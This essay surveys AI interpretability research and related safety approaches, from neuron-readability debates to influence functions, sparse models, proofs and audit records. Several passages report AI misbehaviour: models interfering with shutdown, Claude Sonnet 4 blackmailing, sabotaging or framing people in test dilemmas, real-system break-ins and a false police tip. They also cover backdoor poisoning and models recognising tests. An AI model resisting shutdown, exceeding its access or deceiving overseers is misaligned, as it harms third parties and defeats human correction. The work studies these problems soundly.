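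Research into mechanisms may still be useful, because few people need a one-paragraph explanation of the whole model. The doctor wants to know about one message, or how the model treats messages of one kind. An explanation of the whole model could be as long as an encyclopedia and still be useful if people or programs could look up the part they need. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes another approach, which is to train models to be easier to read.

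The argument about exceptions is harder to answer. An account of the clinic's model that is right about 99 messages in 100 may well be wrong about the unusual message in which a patient mentions chest pain at the end.

Hendrycks and Hiscott support looking inside models, and disagree with other researchers largely about the level at which to look. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that go with a trait such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. They point out that removing whole layers often changes a model's behaviour little, so the organisation of the parts may matter more than any one part.

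### What the percentages measure

On October 15, 2026, Cammarata published an essay arguing nearly the opposite, that single neurons had been readable all along. This was surprising because he and Chris Olah had found the circuit in InceptionV1 that introduced many researchers to superposition. He now thinks they misread that circuit.

Nick Cammarata re-examined the neuron for cats and cars with better tools and concluded that it detects a V shape. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* reports that foxes' faces and V-shaped jets of water also activate it, while round things have the opposite effect. In the circuit he had published with Olah, a feature for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, but those neurons respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera. The older tools generated pictures to show what most activated a neuron, and these tended to look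 like dogs because the training photographs contained so many dogs.

Cammarata thinks most neurons that appear polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things, came to respond to more things in small, sensible steps. One neuron in a language model first detected the letter sequence "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

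To test superposition, he cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. If networks use one neuron for several unrelated things when they run short of neurons, this one should have done so. According to Leiphone, all ten neurons were readable, and each covered a broader category, such as curves and rings. But an early layer of an image network deals with shapes that resemble one another. A language model also has to store many facts that have nothing in common, so it might be more likely to use one neuron for unrelated things.

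Reports of the essay give different percentages because they mix up different networks. The 99 percent in Leiphone's headline refers to the last layer of an image classifier with a more modern design. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata gives figures for "neuron poles", the positive and negative sides of each neuron, which can have different meanings. He estimates from preliminary audits that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how far one looks into weak activations. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons by its most generous measure, though it studied an older model with cruder tools.

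*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, gives more exact results, but for a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Deleting the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in those groups raised the model's average penalty for prediction errors by only 2.9 percent. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using these descriptions, a second model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

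Both results are less impressive than they sound. The 2020 scaling law predicts a rise of about 2.9 percent for a model with a third fewer weights, and a model can lose a particular ability even when the average changes little. Random text is also an easy comparison. Someone told only that a neuron is about Colorado could tell most passages about Colorado from random ones, without knowing whether the neuron also responds to Utah. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description. This undid 73 percent of the damage that could be undone, but only where the neuron was strongly active. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

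The figures in circulation therefore answer quite different questions:

| Figure | Network | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99–100% | Last layer of a modernised image classifier | Neurons that are easy to interpret |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job |
| About 7% | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles not yet understood |
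| 95% | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Accuracy at telling passages that activate a neuron from random text, given its description |
| 73% | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Share of the reparable damage that a simulated neuron undoes |

Other research supports part of Cammarata's view. Months before his essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that circuits built from plain neurons can be as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output instead of what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model activates for both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two share only the name, and in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap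 sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

### Reading the parts and reading the whole

*Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that a researcher there called it a "major moment in scientific history". Three specialists outside Goodfire were less enthusiastic, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who gave the figure of less than 0.01 percent, thinks it gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks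 Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

Cammarata's 90 percent is about single neurons and Hilton's 0.01 percent is about how neurons work together, so both could be about right. Small gaps in understanding add up when a mechanism has many parts. If people understand 97 percent of neuron poles, and a step in the calculation depends on 20 poles picked at random, the chance that they understand all 20 is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 percent. For 100 poles, it is about 5 percent. Cammarata says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

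*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the average penalty from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Reading those 286,000 neurons at one per second, without sleep, would take a person more than three days for a single token. The share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 percent to 21.5 percent, which fits the idea that larger models are tidier. inneratom-ai also plans to test the 90 percent figure, which no outside group has yet done.

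AI agents could do much of this reading, as they already do at Goodfire, so the number alone doesn't make the task impossible. But people would then be relying on some models to interpret others.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, compares Goodfire's results with what interpretability researchers originally set out to do. They wanted to explain harmful behaviour and to anticipate it before it happened, including in models that nobody had built yet. A description based on the texts that activate a neuron today may not cover what it will do in a situation those texts didn't include. For the clinic, it would certainly help to know which neurons respond to chest pain and which to prescriptions. The doctor would still have to find out what makes one group outweigh the other, and whether a new web form would change that.

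### Starting from the problem

Nanda has moved in the opposite direction from Cammarata. He produced the explanation of modular addition, and his team at Google DeepMind worked for years on sparse autoencoders. The team has since given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team now starts from a problem that matters for safety, tries the simplest method first, and uses a more complicated one only if it works better.

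Sometimes the simplest way to explain a model's behaviour doesn't involve its activations. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some models had interfered with a program that was about to shut them down, which looked like a survival instinct. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated the same behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro by reading its chain of thought and changing its instructions. When the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the model stopped interfering. It had most likely been trying to follow two conflicting instructions. The investigation took little effort and was convincing, but it depended on a chain of thought that people could read and trust, which is becoming harder with recent models.

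Google has also put probes into Gemini to look for attempted misuse. Probes take almost no compute to run, but even a good one raises so many false alarms that a slower, more careful check has to follow. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse, and a probe catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. In a million requests, it will raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

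By this pragmatic standard, the results for neurons are mixed. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Unlike those classifiers, they need no labels, which would matter more for a danger that nobody has collected examples of.

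A team that turns to practical goals and works only on problems it can measure will get better at finding faults it already knows how to describe. But people worry most about faults nobody has thought of, and finding those may take the patient, general research that is no longer the main goal of Google DeepMind's team. Zittrain worried that science as a whole would drift in this way, from theory towards answers that work.

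### The 2027 target

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He also hoped that within five to ten years researchers would have something like an MRI scan for AI, which would reveal a wide range of faults, including ones nobody was looking for. He feared that very powerful AI might arrive before researchers had such a tool.

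Anthropic will miss its goal if "by 2027" means the start of that year, which is less than a month away, but has a little over a year left if it means the end. Interpretability is more useful than it was in April 2025. OpenAI has used it to find a cause of emergent misalignment, and Anthropic routinely checks whether a model's activations represent its situation as a test. But people found the best-known faults of 2026 in other ways. Anthropic found three of Claude's break-ins into real systems by scanning written records of its tests, and it took 72 days to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police. No one has reported that a routine scan of a model's internals gave warning of the break-ins or the tip.

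Even in late 2027, it will be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met the target. Researchers cannot say that a method detects most problems unless they know how many it misses. They know that number when they have planted the problems themselves, as in the exercise with four teams. For a model about to be released, they would have to wait for users to find the problems the method missed.

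## What other research would narrow the gap?

Researchers could also narrow the gap by learning to predict what training will produce, designing models that are easier to interpret, proving facts about them, and keeping better records of what they do. Each approach has produced results, though mostly on small networks or narrow questions. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, and only one of the challenges is mainly about tools for interpreting models.

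### A theory of learning

If the clinic's model sorts messages by their opening lines, a good theory of learning could explain why training produced that procedure when others would have fitted the data about as well. It might even let researchers predict the procedure before anyone trained the model.

Simon and colleagues call the theory they expect "learning mechanics". They conclude that the obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, because researchers can record every weight at every step of training. The difference is mostly one of wording, since that complexity is what makes the models technically opaque.

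Mathematicians can already solve some very simple cases exactly. Suppose a network has only two weights, a and b. It multiplies its input by both, and it should learn to multiply by a target number s. If the weights start out equal and training changes them in tiny steps, their product u = ab grows at this rate:

rate of change of u = 2u(s − u)

While u is close to zero, it grows so slowly that the network seems to learn nothing. Then u rises quickly and levels off at s. Starting from u = 0.001, the network takes about 3.5 units of time to get halfway to a target of 1, but only about 1.3 to get halfway to a target of 3. In larger networks of this type, each pattern in the data follows its own curve, so the network learns the strongest patterns first, and each appears fairly suddenly. Something similar might have happened at the clinic if opening lines were the strongest clue in its data,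 but these equations don't cover language models.

The theory's best practical result came in 2022, when Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to adjust training settings, such as the size of each training step, as a network gets wider. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and used the results to train one with 6.7 billion, which did better than the published GPT-3 model of the same size. The tuning took 7 percent as much computation as the training.

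Developers can use that result to train a model efficiently, but not to predict how it will respond to an unusual message. Simon and colleagues aim to predict averages, and accept that no useful theory will describe everything. They also note that nobody has found a simple mathematical description of the training data, which for a language model includes much of what people have written.

### Which examples were responsible?

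Another way to explain a model's behaviour is to find the training examples that caused it. One could remove an example, train the model again and compare the two versions. But *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes that methods that need repeated retraining are too expensive even for models of moderate size. Influence functions estimate the result instead. If a model has n training examples, removing one changes its weights by roughly:

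H⁻¹g / n

Here g lists how steeply the penalty for that example rises with each weight, and H is a table describing how the average penalty curves. Suppose a model with one weight learns the average of ten numbers, and its penalty for each number is half the squared distance between the weight and that number. If the average is 5 and one of the numbers is 14, then g for the 14 is 5 − 14 = −9 and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 14 will lower the average by 0.9. The actual drop is 1, from 5 to 4.

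The matrix H would have 10²² entries for a model with 100 billion weights, so researchers have to approximate it. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic approximated H for models with up to 52 billion weights. In one test, they looked for the training texts that had most influenced a model's answer that it would rather not be shut down. For the largest model, these texts shared the answer's themes, such as survival and machines with human emotions, while for a small model they mainly shared words with the answer.

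It is doubtful how well such lists identify causes. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes the first systematic test of influence functions on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The texts the functions picked out were relevant on average but didn't always have the property the researchers were looking for. A text may rank highly because it has another feature that often occurs alongside that property. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies in which estimated influence only weakly matched the actual effect of changing the data.

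Attribution methods can also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. An AI company might do this if writers demanded payment for their work's influence on its model.

Knowing why a model goes wrong may not be enough to fix it. In a reply to Schliesser, D. S. Battistoli recalls that Amazon had a good idea why its experimental hiring model favoured men, since the model had learned from the company's past hiring. Amazon still couldn't train the bias out and abandoned the project.

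### Training that carries over

Developers can also vary a model's training and see what carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas that gave it a goal and a chance to pursue that goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Rate of misbehaviour |
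| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| The same, with about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite | 19% |

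The advice worked as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test, even though the assistant giving it only talked to a user and never had to act. The answers were already meant to follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. In a final step, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part and rewrote the answer to improve it. Most of the benefit disappeared without this step, so the quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered more than the subject.

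Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the score but not the results of separate audits. Developers who rely on this kind of training may therefore hide a fault from their own test without removing it.

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude had learned to behave well mainly in conversations, and that when it acted as an agent, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI, partly from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

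They also admit that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work, so they are less able to predict what will happen in new settings. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues finding some training that carries over unusually well, because Lindsey was describing what usually happens.

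OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is less encouraging. It found that the effects of training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In Anthropic's experiment, the benefits survived reinforcement learning, but the tasks were chosen to reward harmless behaviour, which made it easier for the benefits to last.

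Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes controlling what a model learns from each example. A model trained on mathematics written in pirate style will get better at mathematics but also start to talk like a pirate. Interpretability tools can show which features each training step would strengthen, so developers could keep the mathematics and reject the pirate style. Deleting the part of the change that strengthens the style fails, because the model learns it another way. Goodfire reports that other methods avoid this problem, though so far they mostly shape fairly simple behaviours.

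Training a model with the same tools that people use to check it could teach the model to evade them. Goodfire suggests using some tools for training and different ones for testing. That would help only if the two sets of tools had different blind spots, which researchers would first have to establish.

### Models built to be read

Developers could build models that people can read instead of trying to explain opaque ones. The statistician Leo Breiman argued against making this a priority in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). In one of his examples, a readable logistic regression mispredicted survival for 17.4 percent of hepatitis patients, while a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, mispredicted it for 12.3 percent. Breiman then scrambled one fact about the patients at a time to see how much accuracy the forest lost. The two facts that mattered most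 were not the ones that stood out in the logistic regression. He concluded that an accurate opaque model can reveal more about the world than a readable one that fits badly.

Breiman also observed that many models often fit the same data almost equally well. With 30 facts about each patient, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a model, and several may do nearly as well as the best. In 2019, Cynthia Rudin used this observation to argue for the opposite conclusion, that if many models are about equally accurate, at least one is likely to be readable. She added that a simplified explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would be the model itself.

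One of Rudin's examples is a set of rules for predicting which defendants will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. They were about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial score that American courts used.

Rudin's argument doesn't extend to language models, because nobody has found a large collection of equally good ones, let alone an interpretable one among them.

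In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections for people to follow. In the most extreme case, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. In one task, a model had to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. One neuron detected quotation marks and another distinguished single from double. An attention step then found the opening mark and copied its type to the end. For the tasks they studied, the circuits, or parts of the model that performed each task, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well on average.

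These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so an answer that costs a tenth of a cent would cost between 10 cents and a dollar. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

Some readability may be much easier to achieve. Cammarata attributes the readable last layer of the modernised image classifier to design changes that engineers had introduced to help deep networks learn, with no change in the model's size or training data. Researchers don't know whether similar changes would do as much for a language model, or make it clearer how its neurons work together.

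Developers might also build a model so that they know where it stores certain knowledge, even if they can't read it. In 2026 Anthropic described a way to confine knowledge with dangerous uses to separate modules that developers can switch off. The method's safety depends on how little of that knowledge ends up elsewhere in the model.

### What a proof can cover

A proof can cover every input in a range, including those nobody has tested. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues applied this idea to 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. They proved, for example, that some of the networks would give correct advice whenever another aircraft was in a certain position and moving in a certain way.

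Each neuron in these networks either passes on a positive number or outputs zero, so 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible combinations of these two states. The researchers' program could rule out most of them without testing each one, but some checks still ran out of time. A model with 100 billion weights is over seven million times as large as these networks.

Faster methods track only the range of values each neuron can take. If two neurons output the same number between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. But a method that tracks only ranges can show only that the result is between −1 and 1. Such errors grow from layer to layer until the guarantee is useless.

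Understanding a model's mechanism can help researchers prove how well it performs. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of proving how accurately tiny transformers pick the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees. But small unexplained errors accumulated and weakened the results. Proofs about large models may depend on interpretability, so they are unlikely to replace it.

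Someone also has to decide what to prove. The clinic might want a guarantee that its model never marks a message about chest pain as routine, and its supplier might define such messages as those containing any of 50 phrases. If "my chest feels tight" isn't on the list, the proof can be valid and a patient who writes those words may still wait. Another proof might show that a dose is safe for a patient with a certain kidney function, but it won't protect a patient whose blood sample the laboratory mixed up with someone else's.

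Park proposes proving a model's claims instead of proving how the model works. When an AI system's reasoning has serious consequences, he would require the system to state the decisive claims in a form that a computer can check, with a proof or certificate. If a model outputs 83 × 97 as the factorization of 8,051, anyone can check it by multiplying, without knowing how the model found the factors. Similarly, a model that recommends drugs could provide a certificate that every dose is within the limit in a named database and that the database lists no two of the drugs as a dangerous combination.

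This would make a model's opacity matter less without reducing it. Park accepts that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question. A more practical limit is that people can't state most of what they want from a language model precisely enough for a proof. The requirement would work for doses and some computer code, but not for whether a reply to a frightened patient is clear and kind.

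### Recorders, registers and access

Investigators need records to find out what went wrong, even though records don't explain a model. Schliesser wonders whether anything like a flight recorder could be built for language models at a reasonable cost. Recording every activation would be expensive. If a model has 100 layers that each pass on 10,000 numbers of two bytes, one token produces two megabytes. A million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each would take up two million gigabytes.

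Someone who has the weights can recompute the activations from the text, so the record could store just the tokens, which would take about four gigabytes. For an agent, the record would also need to include everything the agent read, since web pages change. The main costs are keeping old versions of the model, protecting private conversations and paying people to study the records.

Zittrain wants something like a balance sheet for intellectual debt, which would record where people rely on answers that nobody can explain. He also suggests that once enough of the public uses a system, its owner should deposit copies of its data and algorithms where researchers can study them. This would deal with secrecy first and give researchers a list of the systems they most need to explain. An insurer could also learn from it that two of its suppliers use the same model.

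Getting organisations to fill in a register can be hard. Britain requires central government departments to publish records of certain algorithmic tools, but a parliamentary committee complained in March 2025 that only 33 had appeared by January.

Outside researchers mostly study models whose weights are public. The writer testingthewaters regrets that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether Goodfire's methods would work on models with unpublished designs. The US National Science Foundation has put $9 million into a service that lets researchers experiment on the internals of large open models, but the service can't offer models that companies keep private.

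Some public bodies already have partial access. AISI discovered the July 2026 attack on a software developer through its tests. Anthropic said in August that it planned to work with METR on an independent review of that attack and of its models' break-ins. In both cases the company agreed to the access. Park wants public institutions to have their own access to models, data and experiments, so that the people who judge a system don't depend entirely on its maker.

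Researchers with access to training could answer questions that more testing can't. For example, Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer Claude models behave better in tests. An institution that could repeat part of the training with and without the relevant changes would have a much better chance of finding out. It would need expensive computers and staff whom AI companies also want to hire, and the companies would worry that their models' weights might be stolen.

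### The 2024 agenda at the end of 2026

At least one question on Anwar and colleagues' agenda now has a fairly clear answer. They asked whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text in the training data. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues tested models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 planted documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish in response to a secret phrase, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. Poisoning a larger model therefore doesn't take many more documents, at least with this simple attack.

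Most of the other items that have moved are only partly resolved:

| Challenge in the 2024 agenda | Position at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning generalises in unpredictable ways | Researchers have partly explained emergent misalignment and found some training that carries over better |
| Interpreting features and finding circuits are hard to scale | AI agents can describe neurons in large numbers, but nobody can explain a whole model |
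| Written reasoning may be misleading | Experiments have confirmed this, and newer models can do more without writing |
| Widely shared models may cause correlated failures | Researchers have measured shared errors but disagree about the cause |
| Trade-offs between safety and performance are poorly understood | Gao and colleagues have measured the cost of one kind of readability |
| Governance is lacking | Several laws require reports and audits, but not explanations of mechanisms |

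The agenda also has a long section on the weaknesses of evaluations, but none of its headings is about models recognising when they are being tested. This has since become one of testers' main concerns, so the list of open questions has grown while researchers have worked through it.

### Does understanding also speed up AI?

Some of this research could make AI more capable as well as easier to understand. Yang's method lets developers train large models more cheaply. Simon and colleagues list faster training among the practical benefits of a theory, and Goodfire expects its approach to let models learn from fewer examples. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues for judging attribution methods by how much they help developers decide what to train on. If powerful models are dangerous because nobody understands them, research that helps developers build them sooner could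 defeat its own purpose.

Suppose dangerous models are five years away, but reliable ways of checking them are ten years away. A discovery that brings both forward by a year still leaves a gap of five years. Research narrows the gap only if it speeds up checking by more years than it speeds up building.

These kinds of research differ greatly in how much they could also make models more capable. Flight recorders, registers and outside access add almost nothing to a model's capability. Sparse models are far too expensive to give anyone an advantage, and Park's certificates concern particular answers. A general theory of learning is the hardest case, because the same equations could help a company both predict a fault and train a stronger model.

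Companies have made rapid progress by trial and error, so withholding theory wouldn't necessarily slow them much. But publishing it could still do harm, because a good theory could speed companies up by replacing many expensive trials. Public money would be easiest to justify for work that companies have little reason to fund, such as giving independent researchers access to models and testing whether explanations are right.
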